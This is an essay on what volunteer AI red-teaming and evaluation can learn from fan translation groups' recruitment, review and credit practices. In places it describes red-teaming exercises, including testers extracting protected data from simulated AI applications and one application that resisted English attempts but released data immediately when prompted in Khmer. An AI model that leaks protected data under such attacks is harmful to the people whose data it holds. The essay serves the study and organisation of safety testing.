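# Lessons from Fan Translation Communities for Volunteer Red-Teaming and AI Evaluation

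## Fan translation groups and volunteer AI testing

Fan translation is the unpaid translation of foreign television, film and comics by people who enjoy them, usually without the copyright owner's permission. Most of it comes from fan translation groups, which are lasting teams of volunteers that publish under a shared name. A fansub is a film or television episode subtitled by fans. A scanlation (from "scan" and "translation") is a comic that fans have scanned, translated and re-lettered. The people who make them are called fansubbers and scanlators. Many groups divide the work into small tasks, test recruits, have members review each other's work and keep written codes of conduct.

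Volunteer AI testing is newer than fan translation. Companies, governments and nonprofits invite outsiders, who are unpaid or compete only for prizes, to look for faults in AI systems. The organisers have to recruit strangers, check their submissions and keep them interested, and fan translation groups have dealt with versions of those problems for decades. No published study appears to have tried fan translators' methods on AI testing, so the strength of any lesson drawn by analogy depends on how similar the two kinds of work are.

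### From tape clubs to online groups

American fansubbing grew out of clubs for anime, or Japanese animation. Home video recorders reached the American and Japanese mass markets in 1975, and fans began to record shows and mail tapes to each other. *Celebrating Two Decades of Unlawful Progress* (Leonard, 2005) reconstructs this history partly from interviews with people who ran the clubs. Through most of the 1980s, the tapes had no translation. A club member might watch a fifteenth-generation copy, with the Japanese commercials still in it, and follow the plot using a booklet of English dialogue 25 or 30 pages long.

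The first known fansub, from 1986, was an episode of the series *Lupin III* that someone subtitled scene by scene on a home computer. The equipment then cost about $4,000, and subtitling an episode took more than a hundred hours. Prices fell quickly. In May 1989 a team of three, the Ranma Project, released the first fansub to circulate widely, two episodes of the comedy *Ranma ½*. One member translated, another worked on the English, and the third added the subtitles to the video. By Leonard's count, there were about four such groups at the time of a 1991 convention and fifteen after another convention the next year. Fansubbers began releasing digital files over the internet in 1998, and by about 2002 these had overtaken tapes.

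The fans did this largely because nobody else would. Japanese companies had given up on the American market in 1982, and the American firms that did buy anime tended to cut it down for children. One distributor removed half an hour from Hayao Miyazaki's film *Nausicaä of the Valley of the Wind* and renamed most of the characters. Fans wanted to see the originals, and many also wanted to make converts. Leonard calls their network a "proselytization commons", meaning a shared stock of material that people use to advance a cause. (He taught a course on anime and argues that the copying helped to create a paying audience, so his account of the fans' motives is a friendly one, and it leans on what they remember of themselves.)

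Chinese fansubbing started later and for somewhat different reasons. Wang (2017), in *Fansubbing in China*, dates it to 2001, when broadband reached the major cities. Gao and Shen (2024), in *More than just non-professional translators*, give the same year and note that China joined the World Trade Organisation then. The early groups subtitled anime, cut the episodes into short clips and attached them to bulletin board posts. American series followed in 2003, beginning with *Friends*. State censorship and import limits were a bigger obstacle than a lack of commercial interest. They kept out many foreign programmes, some of which people could watch only as fansubs. Cinema tickets and official discs were also expensive.

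Scanlation has a longer and patchier history. Fanlore's *History of Scanlation*, a page on a fan-run wiki, begins in 1977, when a group of four translated Osamu Tezuka's manga (Japanese comic) *Phoenix* with his informal approval. Other fans shared photocopied translations in the 1980s. The first modern group, Mangascans, formed in April 2000, and output then grew to as many as 50 chapters a day in the mid-2000s and 100 by 2009. By then, many small groups were racing to release the same few popular titles. The daily totals are rough because Fanlore takes its figures from another fan site, and its account has less detail after 2010.

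### The production chain for an episode

Two ethnographies published in 2016, in which researchers followed fan translators at work, give the closest view of what members of a group do. *Fansubbing from Spanish to Chinese* (2016) describes the larger of the two groups under an invented name, "The Burrow". The researchers went through its recruitment process and worked as fansubbers between February and June of that year. The Burrow had about 250 active members. Half, 125 people, belonged to the Spanish subgroup, and the others worked from English or in postproduction. A Chinese online encyclopedia credited the group with 328 episodes from nine completed series, along with 40 films. An administrator ran the group, each subgroup had a sub-administrator, and each series had a director who supervised the people working on it.

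During the fieldwork, the Spanish subgroup was subtitling *Física o Química*, a television series from Spain. Source personnel first found and downloaded the video of an episode, usually through the file-sharing system BitTorrent. Transcribers then wrote down the Spanish dialogue, which is hard for a learner because the characters talk fast and colloquially. They slowed the playback and typed "XXX" wherever they couldn't make out a word. Correctors fixed errors in the transcript and tried to fill those gaps. Timers then used a subtitling program, Aegisub, to set when each line appears and disappears, and altered lines that didn't fit the screen.

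The translators started work only at this point. They typed the Chinese into the timed file on a new line under the Spanish, because The Burrow's viewers see both languages at once. Under the house rules, they had to leave out redundant interjections and most commas and full stops, though the group also valued inventive renderings. Editors reviewed the result for content, style and timing, and the director passed the finished bilingual subtitles to postproduction. Typesetters then adjusted the lettering to the group's usual look, put the pseudonyms of everyone who had worked on the episode next to the names of the programme's makers, and added the group's code of ethics at the beginning of the series. Encoders merged the picture and subtitles into one file of reasonable size, which the director uploaded to the group's forum with a spoiler-free summary.

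The group's entry test is meant to match a normal workload. In the sample tasks recorded in *Fansubbing from Spanish to Chinese*, a prospective transcriber received 4 minutes of video and a prospective translator received 13. Transcribing therefore seems to have taken more work per minute of video than translating.

YYeTs, once the largest fansubbing group in China, shortened that stage by using the closed captions that broadcasters supply for deaf viewers as a ready-made transcript. Wang, who joined as a trainee for two weeks, reports that the group recruited people in the United States and Canada to record programmes off the air and extract the captions. After that, the order was much the same as at The Burrow. Translators worked first, followed by editors working alongside the people who set the timing, then a postproduction team, and finally senior members who uploaded the file. The group's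 own technical team had written the subtitling software.

Both accounts are limited as evidence. The three main informants at The Burrow all held management posts, and Wang left before finishing the trial period because the workload was unsustainable. The accounts are good sources on who does what and in which order, but neither measured how accurate the finished subtitles were.

### The shorter chain for a comic

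Comics have no soundtrack, so translating them involves graphic work instead of transcription and timing. Valero Porras and Cassany (2016), in *Translation by fans for fans*, studied a Spanish-language manga translation group between October 2014 and June 2015. Its 25 members were aged 17 to 42 and lived across Spain and Latin America. The group had 42 active projects, each a manga title. Three co-managers assigned the projects to members and published new chapters every fortnight.

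The group translated from English scanlations, which English-speaking groups had made from Japanese, Chinese or Korean. Each project therefore began with a co-manager writing to the English-language group to ask for two permissions, one to use its scanned pages and one to use its translation. If the English-language group granted only one, the co-manager had to find another group that would grant the other, or drop the project. The members treated these permissions as binding, even though the whole activity went on without the publishers' consent.

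Once both permissions were granted, a cleaner and a translator could start work at the same time. The cleaner erased the English lettering with image-editing software and redrew any artwork underneath. The translator wrote the Spanish text in a word processor, marking which lines were speech, thought or sound effects. A typesetter then fitted the Spanish into the speech bubbles, which was awkward because the artist had shaped them for vertical writing. A proofreader checked the spelling, looked for empty bubbles and tested whether the dialogue sounded natural, then emailed corrections to the typesetter. The co-managers collected the approved chapters, compressed them and posted the links.

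When a passage made no sense, the proofreader checked it against the English version. This could catch mistakes in the translation from English to Spanish, but a mistake the English-speaking group had already made would probably survive unless one of the few members who knew some Japanese noticed it. Valero Porras and Cassany did not count such errors. They focused on one co-manager and recorded her screen 97 times as she worked, so their study is unusually detailed but has a very narrow sample.

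### How volunteers test AI systems

An AI evaluation is any structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Some evaluations resemble school exams, with fixed questions and a count of correct answers. Red-teaming is a form of evaluation in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. It draws on computer security, where specialists attack a network to find its weak points before a criminal does.

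Beyond that core, practice varies a good deal. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) uses a working definition of red-teaming as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, typically in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation, but it reports no consensus in the field on the scope of red-teaming or how to assess the results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published examples, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. Some organisers asked for bad behaviour of any sort, while others named a single area such as medicine. Sessions ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some organisers accepted people with no stated expertise, and others wanted licensed professionals. Inducements included fixed pay, prize money and appeals to contribute to AI safety. Some instructions never stated what would count as harmful,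 so red-teamers may have to guess what counts as a finding, whereas fansubbers know what a finished episode looks like.

A volunteer's report that a system failed is a submission, and a submission that the organisers accept as a real failure under their rules is a break. Volunteers take part in four main ways:

- At a public event, organisers open one or more systems to a crowd for a fixed period, in a hall or online, and collect the failures that people find.
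- In a prize competition, participants try to produce breaks and only the most successful of them earn money.
- A standing open project stays open for months or years while contributors write test questions or tasks for a shared collection.
- On a public voting site, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into a ranking.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three public events that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence helped to run in late 2024. The first was an online pilot with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, open to any US resident aged eighteen or over. The 457 people who enrolled tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser get its facts wrong and a film guide reveal spoilers. From the thirty highest scorers, the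 organisers picked testers for a second event, held in person at a security conference that October. Four owners of AI products had applied to have their products tested there. In the third event, run with a Singapore government agency, participants looked for bias across nine countries and languages.

Kennedy and colleagues argue that a company's own testers are often too similar to one another and too close to the product to examine enough of the ways it can fail. This is a reasonable case for involving the public, but several of the authors work for the organisations that ran the events, and a large enrolment does not by itself show that public testers found problems the company's testers had missed.

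The two activities also differ in who can judge the work. Gao and Shen consider viewers to be, to a certain extent, the most appropriate judges of a fansub, since many Chinese viewers now know enough English to compare the subtitles with the dialogue as they watch. The 327 respondents to their 2021 survey rated fansubbers' translation quality at an average of 3.5 out of 5. Most were under 30 and came to the survey through links on a messaging app, so they were not a representative sample of the public. Red-teaming has no comparable audience. The organisers decide whether a submission is a break or hand the decision to an automated judge, an AI model that rates another model's output.

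| | Fan translation | Volunteer AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Product | A subtitled episode or a translated comic chapter | A set of breaks, a collection of tests or a ranking of models |
| User | Viewers and readers who lack the original language | Developers, public bodies and people choosing a model |
| Judge of quality | Editors and proof-readers before release, the audience after it | Organisers or an automated judge; on voting sites, the voters |
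| Usual reward | On-screen credit, status in the group, access to material | Prize money, a place on a scoreboard, a sense of helping AI safety |
| Legal position | Usually infringes copyright, though owners and governments have often tolerated it | Authorised where the system's owner has agreed; elsewhere the owner's terms of use apply |

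## The argument for learning from fan translators

The case for borrowing from fan translation groups has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some fan translation groups produce dependable work without pay.
2. They manage this because of arrangements that an outsider can identify, such as entry tests, review by other members and public credit.
3. Volunteer AI testing meets the conditions under which those arrangements work.
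4. Adopting the arrangements would therefore improve volunteer AI testing.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. For example, if the groups do good work mainly because they love the programmes, copying their entry test would add inconvenience and bring little benefit.

### How dependable the groups are

Dependable work is on time and accurate, and the evidence on timing is much better than the evidence on accuracy. *The Art of Subtitling* (Wu, 2019) describes a year Wu spent translating for Ragbear, a Chinese group of about 150 translators that subtitles British and American television. For popular series, Ragbear tried to publish on the day of broadcast. An editor would typically split an hour-long episode of about 800 lines among three people, who could translate it in roughly three hours. One editor told Wu that he had once finished four sets of subtitles in twelve hours.

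Accuracy is harder to establish. Łukasz Bogucki, a translation scholar whom Wu cites, concluded in 2009 that amateur subtitles were largely inaccurate, partly because their makers had no complete script. Wu expected groups that now start from full English captions to be more accurate, but studied the style of Ragbear's subtitles and left measuring accuracy to later research. Viewers' ratings can't establish accuracy either, since many viewers don't know the original language well enough to notice a mistake.

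Researchers could measure the quality of fan subtitles. *The FAR model* sets out a scoring system that deducts points when subtitles lose the speaker's meaning, sound unnatural or are hard to read, and includes a trial on Swedish fansubs. The scoring needs only the published files, so researchers could apply it to the work of groups that refuse interviews or no longer exist.

That matters because the existing studies mostly cover groups that lasted and let a researcher in. Liu (2024), in *Cultural Identity Construction and Intercultural Communication in a Digital Era*, started from a database of 116 Chinese groups. She picked four for their age, size and popularity, and passed over small, new groups partly because their members came and went. That suited a study of how fansubbers see themselves, but it left out the groups most likely to fail. The leaders of three of the four then turned her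 down, so her inside evidence comes from YYeTs, which she had already joined. One of the three was Ragbear, which Wu had chosen in 2010 partly because it was the most welcoming group available. Yet by 2020 a manager was telling Liu that members could not give interviews about the group.

The same thing happens inside the groups. The 23 people who agreed to let Wu study them were Ragbear's most active members. *Fansubbing from Spanish to Chinese* got access to The Burrow through a friend who led one of its subgroups.

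None of this refutes the first premise, which claims only that *some* groups are dependable. A few surviving groups are enough to show that, at least for speed and volume. But an organiser of AI tests wants to know how often groups that adopt such arrangements succeed, and we can't learn that from survivors alone, because the groups that collapsed may have had entry tests and editors too.

### What explains their results

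*Fansubbing from Spanish to Chinese* describes The Burrow's entry tests, probation and monthly performance points as "proven" organisational strategies. But the study didn't compare The Burrow with a group that lacked those strategies, or with The Burrow before it adopted them. Wang's account of YYeTs and Wu's account of Ragbear don't make such comparisons either. Ethnographies like these can't show how much worse the subtitles would be without the rules.

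Devotion is the obvious rival explanation. Most of Wu's interviewees had joined mainly to practise English, but the long-serving members stayed for the friendships and the programmes. One had joined because she couldn't stand to see her favourite show "butchered by bad translation". Editors' tastes strongly influenced which series the group took on, and a translator could get an obscure one made by finding an editor who was interested in it. Wu concludes that community and a love of popular culture keep people going, and that a sense of responsibility can't do so for long. The Burrow study acknowledges that it could not address motivation.

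Better materials may also explain some of the quality. If Bogucki was right that amateurs made mistakes because they had no script, then captions taken from the broadcast would improve the subtitles of even a group with no entry test.

Cause and effect may even run the other way, with popularity leading groups to organise. Orrego-Carmona and Lee (2017), in *Non-Professional Subtitling*, introduce a chapter by Zongxiao Rong, who found that demand for fast output and competition between groups had driven Chinese fansubbers to adopt a hierarchy. Entry tests could also have followed popularity, because a group needs plenty of applicants before it can turn people away.

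### Separating rules from enthusiasm

Research on other volunteer projects better isolates the effect of a rule. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2020) studied 136 wikis hosted by Wikia (now Fandom), whose wikis cover popular culture and other subjects such as software and food. All 136 had let anyone edit before they began requiring an account. Hill and Shaw compared each wiki with itself over the eight weeks before and after the change, allowing for its existing trend. Contributors were presumably about as keen on the subject the week after the change as the week before, so a sudden jump suggests that the rule caused it.

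On a typical wiki, edits that someone later undid completely fell 77%, from 44 a week to 10. Edits that stood fell 34%, from 617 to 409. The bad share of all edits therefore went from about 7% to about 2%, but the wiki lost roughly six good edits for every bad one it avoided. Even people who already had accounts contributed less, possibly because they had fewer newcomers' edits to respond to.

Administrators generally chose to introduce the rule, which could have distorted the results. Hill and Shaw found no sign that it did, but they could not exclude the possibility. The effect also varied a good deal between wikis, and they estimate that the number of edits that stood went up on 50 of them.

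Hill and Shaw think this is a bad tradeoff for most wikis, where undoing a bad edit is easy, but that it could be a good one where each bad contribution does serious damage. For AI testing, the tradeoff could go either way. A barrier could save experts from spending an hour ruling out a worthless submission, but it may also put off the only person who would have found a particular failure. Passing a fan group's entry test also takes much more effort than opening an account, so the wiki figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

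Some rules seem to have fewer drawbacks. In 2016 the researcher J. Nathan Matias tested the effect of posting a science forum's rules at the top of its discussions. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, a first-time commenter had a 52.5% chance of complying with the rules when they weren't displayed. Posting them raised by 8.4% the chance that moderators would let a newcomer's comment stand, and more people took part.

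Credit also has an effect of its own. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) took 200 of the most productive 1% of Wikipedia's editors, none of whom had ever received a "barnstar", an award that one editor posts on another's page as thanks. They gave barnstars to 100 of them at random and tracked all 200 for 90 days. They report that the award raised median productivity by 60%. The medians they give, 2.94 and 2.21 times an editor's output in the month before, are only a third apart, and the 60% seems to come from subtracting that first month from both. Because the recipients were chosen at random, prior enthusiasm can't explain the difference. Of the 19 editors who stopped altogether, only five had received the award.

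These experiments make the second premise more believable than the fan studies alone do, since they show that rules and credit can change what volunteers do. But they measured quite different outcomes. The barnstar experiment measured the number of edits, not their quality, and its participants were already editing heavily, so it gives no reason to think that credit can replace devotion.

### Whether AI testing is similar enough

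The third premise depends on what made the arrangements work for fans. Four conditions look important, and volunteer AI testing clearly meets only one of them.

| Condition | Fan translation | Volunteer AI testing | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisible tasks | An editor can cut an episode into parts and join them up again | Organisers can divide the work by product, language or type of harm | Mostly |
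| Visible results | The finished episode appears with the translators' pseudonyms on it | Testers may see a score but not what the developer did about a break | In doubt |
| A caring audience | Fans wait for the episode, and praise or criticise it | Developers and public bodies use the results, often out of the testers' sight | In doubt |
| Low stakes from error | A bad line spoils a joke or confuses a scene | A missed failure may reach the public, and a false one wastes experts' time | In doubt, and false for serious hazards |

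Red-teamers can divide their work more easily than they can tell when it is complete. Three translators who each take a third of an episode will cover every line, but there is no list of all the ways an AI system can fail.

Organisers could make testers' work more visible by publishing accepted breaks with the finders' names, as far as safety allows, and telling each tester what changed as a result. An audience is harder to arrange. Fansubbers belong to the audience they work for and would have watched the show anyway. Some people would surely probe AI systems anyway too, but an organiser can't assume that of a crowd recruited for one weekend.

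The analogy is weakest when it comes to the consequences of error. A fan group can publish a slightly wrong subtitle tonight and correct it next week. If volunteers testing a medical chatbot miss a dangerous answer, the developer may take the lack of a report as reassurance. Other AI errors are less serious, and an AI film guide that gives away endings is about as harmless as a bad subtitle. Fan methods are therefore better suited to testing low-stakes products, or to a first search whose results specialists then check, than to deciding whether a system is safe to release.

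### Other models of volunteer work

Of the other possible models for volunteer red-teaming, the closest in subject matter is the bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders who report security flaws in its software. Bounty hunters submit much the same thing as red-teamers, and bounty programmes have to sort good reports from bad ones. They are less helpful for learning how to keep unpaid volunteers working.

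Open-source software is a better guide than fan translation to reviewing contributions. A newcomer proposes a change, an established member accepts or rejects it, and automated tests can catch some mistakes before that review. The discussion usually stays online even after a project ends, so researchers can study failures without asking permission. Wikipedia has the same advantage because it keeps the history of its articles.

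Citizen science, in which members of the public help with research, offers tasks for which the organisers can establish the right answer. AI testers badly need such tasks. *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort* (Lyons and Zhang, 2019) reports an experiment on the Zooniverse platform in which 3,300 volunteers were invited to classify photographs of Kenyan rangeland. A third received an extra sentence about what the work would achieve, a third one about the labour it would save, and the rest neither. The researchers scored the answers against their own classifications and, for the vegetation, those of the herders who had taken the pictures.

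Only 197 people took part. Those who had read a sentence about the purpose of the work got every question about a photograph right 49% of the time, compared with 35% for those who had read no extra sentence. Those who had read the sentence about labour did so 45% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance. Both sentences also led people to classify fewer photographs, so the number of accurate classifications was about the same. Lyons and Zhang could not tell whether the sentences had made volunteers more careful or had attracted different volunteers. Any entry test for red-teamers would raise the same question, though in this study the researchers could at least measure accuracy.

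Wikipedia and citizen science, then, have the better evidence on cause and effect, but fan translation is more informative about difficulties that those projects mostly avoid. One is working to a deadline, which testers face before a product launch and Wikipedia editors do not. Ragbear rushed its popular American series and let other work take as long as it needed, including more than three months for a British television film adapted from a poem. Another difficulty is that errors can stay hidden from the people who rely on the work. A reader who spots a mistake in Wikipedia can usually fix it, but a viewer who needs the subtitles has to trust the people who made them, much as a developer has to trust testers who report finding nothing.

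Fan groups also work under legal threat. Zhu recounts in *The Therapeutic and the Transgressive* that the Chinese government arrested more than a dozen people affiliated with YYeTs in February 2021. Zhu argues that such dangers have not deterred "die-hard" fansubbers. That may well be true of them, but a study of people who still make fansubs is unlikely to include anyone the arrests frightened off. The study therefore offers little reassurance to organisers who hope that volunteers will test AI systems without the owner's permission.

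## Recruiting volunteers through tests, probation and open events

An entry requirement can improve a group of volunteers in two ways. It can show who is able to do the work, for example by asking applicants to translate a few minutes of dialogue and having an editor mark the result. It can also filter out people who aren't very serious, because they tend to drop out when joining takes a lot of effort, even if nobody ever looks at their work.

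A screening test mostly rejects people who do poor work, while a demanding entry procedure deters people who care too little, as well as people with full-time jobs or small children, some of whom would have been very good. Fan groups tend to use procedures that have both effects, so it takes some care to work out which part is worth copying.

### Joining a fansub group

Liu collected the entry rules of YYeTs from its recruitment page and also went through the procedure herself. Applicants had to be fans of foreign programmes, know both English and Chinese, and have time to spare, including at least one weekday online between nine and four. They had to stay for at least three months and could not belong to another fansub group. The procedure had five steps:

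1. The applicant emailed a form giving their level of English, favourite genres, free time, occupation, subtitling experience and expectations of the group.
2. The group sent back its subtitling tools and format rules, which the applicant studied alone.
3. The applicant took three tests, one on formats and two on English, by making Chinese subtitles for video clips.
4. A successful applicant signed a confidentiality agreement, joined the group's chatroom and posted at least seven photographs from daily life, to show the other members that they were a real person.
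5. The recruit spent three months on probation and subtitled 180 minutes of video under an experienced member, who decided whether they could stay.

Plagiarism, misconduct or a late task counted as failure. Anyone who failed probation had to wait at least six months before applying again.

Liu's test clips, each about 140 lines long, came from two American series in genres she had named on her form. YYeTs published such shows on the day of broadcast, so she had ten hours to finish. She had a degree in translation and had made subtitles before, but she still found the task very demanding, partly because she was also learning the software. Before she could move on to the next test, she had to find a group leader willing to assess her work and get that person's approval within five days.

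The marked subtitles screened applicants fairly realistically, since the real job also had tight deadlines. Having to track down an assessor had little to do with translation and mainly made the procedure harder. Liu reports that many half-hearted applicants gave up once they saw how complex and tedious the procedure was, and that the group took the effort as proof of determination. She gives no figures, and some who gave up may have been excellent translators with little free time. The weekday rule looks especially likely to exclude such people, because it favours students over people with ordinary jobs.

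Liu suspects that the rule against joining a second group comes from competition between groups over resources and speed. Organisers of AI tests would have little reason to copy it. A tester who has worked on several systems may well bring useful experience to the next one.

The Burrow, the Spanish-to-Chinese group, made joining easier. According to *Fansubbing from Spanish to Chinese*, it recruited all year and wanted as many new members as possible. Applicants wrote to the administrator, who asked about their availability, experience and motivation. Approved applicants joined a chat for applicants and had to accept the group's rules of conduct. They then received a software tutorial and a sample of the normal workload for the job they wanted. The group regularly changed the samples, which presumably made it harder to copy an earlier applicant's answers.

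Successful applicants chose a series and began two months of probation, during which they had to take the work seriously and finish it on time. Members could ask for leave, but the group expelled people who missed deadlines or lost contact after warnings.

Probation can show whether a recruit will still be translating punctually after two months, while a short test shows only whether they can translate. The group also gets some useful work from the recruit in the meantime. However, experienced members have to spend time supervising each recruit and checking their work. A group that recruits faster than it can supervise would have to shorten probation or let standards slip.

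### How scanlation groups advertise

Scanlation groups often can't be as choosy. Fabretti (2016), in *The Use of Translation Notes in Manga Scanlation*, explains that they usually put recruitment notices on the front page of their releases so that readers know when a series needs help. If nobody fills a vacancy, the group may publish late, drop the series or close. One chapter reportedly takes about 30 hours of work, and few volunteers keep that up for long. A database Fabretti consulted listed more than five thousand groups, but only about a thousand were active. Surviving groups are therefore constantly recruiting and training readers, and they tell candidates plainly that scanlation is a hobby, not a job.

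Many groups test people only on the job they want to do. The notice *join forgotten scans*, on a site that tracks scanlation releases, lists separate tests for Japanese translators, Chinese translators, proofreaders, cleaners and typesetters. Editors take both the cleaning and typesetting tests. The group marks each test on a points scale and sends feedback to everyone who takes one, so even unsuccessful applicants get some training. Applicants for quality checking can apply by email without a test, although they're supposed to catch everyone else's mistakes.

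The DANMEI Project's notice, *danmei project is recruiting permission granted by authors bl manhua*, is stricter. It asks for experienced cleaners who can redraw colour artwork in Chinese comics. Applicants send their best piece of past work and their latest, along with the original pages, and then clean some test images. The originals let the group see how much the applicant changed, and the latest piece helps it check whether the best one was a fluke. But beginners have no past work to send, so a group that recruits this way depends on other groups to train people.

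AI testers also do several different jobs. Someone who is good at noticing bad chatbot advice in Tagalog may be poor at writing up the problem for an engineer. An organiser who tests everyone on both skills will lose people who could have worked well in pairs.

### What a second test gains and loses

An invented example shows the tradeoff. Suppose 100 people apply to join a group and 30 of them can do the work. If 80% of the able applicants and 20% of the others pass the entry test, the group admits 24 of the 30 able people and 14 of the other 70. Of its 38 recruits, 63% are able.

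If the group adds a second test with the same pass rates, about 19 able people and 3 others pass both. Able people now make up 87% of the recruits, but there are only 22 recruits, and the group has lost about 11 of the 30 able people it wanted.

| Entry rule | Able recruits | Other recruits | Total | Share able |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 30 | 70 | 100 | 30% |
| Pass one test | 24 | 14 | 38 | 63% |
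| Pass both of two tests | 19.2 | 2.8 | 22 | 87% |
| Pass either of two tests | 28.8 | 25.2 | 54 | 53% |

The group in the last row gives everyone a second chance. It keeps nearly all the able applicants, but almost half of its recruits can't do the work.

These figures assume that the tests are independent, meaning that an able person who fails one is no more likely than any other able person to fail the other. Two translation tests with the same software and deadline probably aren't independent. In the extreme case, the same people would pass both, and the second test would take up everyone's time without changing who got in. Probation makes a better second test because it measures different things, such as reliability.

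The result also depends heavily on who applies. If only 10 of the 100 applicants were able, one test would let in 8 of them and 18 others, so 31% of the recruits would be able. Fan groups have an advantage because their applicants are mostly readers and viewers who already know what a good translation looks like. An organiser who invites the general public to test an AI system may start with a much lower share of able applicants.

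The example assumes that all 100 people take the test, so it ignores the effort of getting in. Suppose the procedure is so tiresome that half of them give up first, and able people are as likely to give up as the rest. One test would then let in 12 able people and 7 others. The share of able recruits would still be 63%, but the group would be half the size. A tiresome procedure improves the mix only if the people the group doesn't want are more likely to give up, and nobody seems to have measured whether that happens in fan groups.

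The effect of losing 11 able people depends on the work. A fansub group that needs three translators for an episode will hardly notice, because the 19 it kept can do the same job. Red-teamers are less interchangeable, so the same loss could do more harm.

### Who counts as able

The calculation assumes that organisers can recognise an able tester. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, found that practitioners disagree about this. The researchers conducted 26 interviews and observed three public events: one at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023, an expert-led one on election misinformation, and a community event in the Greenwood District of Tulsa, Oklahoma. They found interviewees through their own contacts and did not aim for a representative sample, so the interviews are better evidence of what practitioners disagree about than of how common each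 view is.

Their interviewees valued knowledge of how AI systems work, professional knowledge of a field such as medicine, and cultural knowledge, which members of a community have of what others in it would find wrong or offensive. An expert on AI governance, whom the study calls Zhì, thought organisers no longer respected knowledge of AI. Zhì complained that some testers were "literally people you pick off the street" and asked why anyone should trust their results. Another interviewee, who audits algorithms, felt that experts like herself were less representative of the systems' users.

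Both views have some merit. One community college student asked a model about her small home town in India and got only a general answer. This took no technical skill, but most professional testers wouldn't have known enough about the town to judge the answer. In Tulsa, a model failed to answer a participant's questions about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black neighbourhood in Georgia that now lies under a reservoir. Yet a participant at the same event thought most people there were close to beginners and the organisers had given them too much at once, saying, "It's kind of hard to give caviar to a baby." People with rare knowledge may contribute little if nobody teaches them the basics first, which is a good reason to copy The Burrow's tutorial along with its test.

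Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, argue that members of the public don't need experience of adversarial testing, because their role is to find failures in everyday or unintended uses that experts may not anticipate. Several of them also worked on the paper by Kennedy and colleagues, so their argument is not independent support for public events. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), who have tested Microsoft's products, are more cautious. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, they list as an open question whether open red-teaming projects could draw on people from many different backgrounds.

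For some subjects, the best-qualified testers may also be the most vulnerable. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) argues for involving people who are the targets of a stereotype, because stereotypes are subtle and depend on context. It also warns that the work could harm their well-being. Before such people commit, organisers should therefore tell them what they are likely to read and make it easy to decline.

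Some studies exclude applicants who are too skilled. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an unreleased model would make people without expert knowledge better at planning attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Experts therefore only graded the results. In most subject areas, recruits needed some knowledge but not too much. For chemistry, they needed at least one college-level course but could not have finished a degree in the subject.

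To find such participants, the researchers contacted more than 7,000 people through professors, student mailing lists and social media, and over 2,000 registered. After checking every registration by hand, they had 527 usable teams (elsewhere they call these 527 participants, so a team was apparently one person). That is more than 13 invitations for each usable team. The totals combine people who didn't qualify with people who lost interest, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from screening and how much from the effort of taking part.

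### Inviting testers by language

The Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge of January 2026, run by a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), was by invitation only but covered a wide range of languages. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), partner institutes in 14 Asian countries each nominated five people who were proficient in English and in a language of their country. (IMDA says that more than 80 people took part, although 14 groups of five would make 70.) The participants included linguists and sociologists as well as specialists in AI and computer security.

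The testers had a hands-on training session, practised on a sample application and received a briefing on the rules, but there was no entry test. They then had three hours to get protected data out of simulated AI applications, with half the time for seven challenges in English and half for the same seven in the regional language. Everyone completed at least one challenge in each language, but only six people completed all of them.

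IMDA sorted the testers' methods into four groups and compared their attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts that ended in a break. The rate for one group was 22% in English and 53% in the regional languages. The regional rate was 11 percentage points higher than the English rate for a second group, 1 point higher for a third and 11 points lower for the fourth. The comparison is rough because the same people attempted the same challenges in both languages, so what they learned in one may have helped them in the other, and because the regional figures are averages across very different languages.

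One case in an earlier summary, IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), shows how large the gap between languages can be. A participant working in English needed 58 techniques and just over an hour to extract data from an application. The same application released the data immediately when prompted in Khmer. IMDA chose this example to make a point, so it isn't typical, but a team that tested only in English could easily have concluded that the application was fairly secure.

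Speakers of one regional language also can't replace speakers of another. Vietnamese testers solved their easy challenges within 30 minutes, but their approach worked much less well on applications in other languages, such as Malay.

The organisers preserved this variety by deciding on the languages first and then choosing people. An entry test that treats all applicants alike doesn't guarantee it. Suppose three of the 30 able applicants in the earlier example speak Khmer. If they pass each test as often as other able people do, each has a 64% chance of passing both, and the chance that all three are rejected is only about 5%. But if the tests are in fast, idiomatic English and only 40% of able Khmer speakers pass each one, each applicant has a 16% chance of getting in, and the chance that all three are rejected rises to 59%.

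The organiser might never notice, because the share of able people among the recruits would fall only from 87% to about 86%. Strict entry harms diversity most when a test demands something the work doesn't need and people from the same background tend to lack it. Testing applicants on a sample of the real task, in the language they will use for the work, avoids much of this problem.

Invitations have a similar weakness. The Singapore testers spoke many languages, but all knew English well and were known to a university, research centre or public body. That probably left out many future users of AI applications in the testers' countries, especially those who speak no English.

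### Open entry with graded access

The opposite approach is to let almost anyone take part at first and become selective later. Kennedy and colleagues did this with their two US events in 2024. They made the rules for joining the online pilot as permissive as possible, but also invited people with relevant expertise, such as lawyers and software engineers. Only the top 30 of the pilot's 457 participants could go on to the in-person event, where testers were also responsible for judging how useful a government list of AI risks was as a guide to testing.

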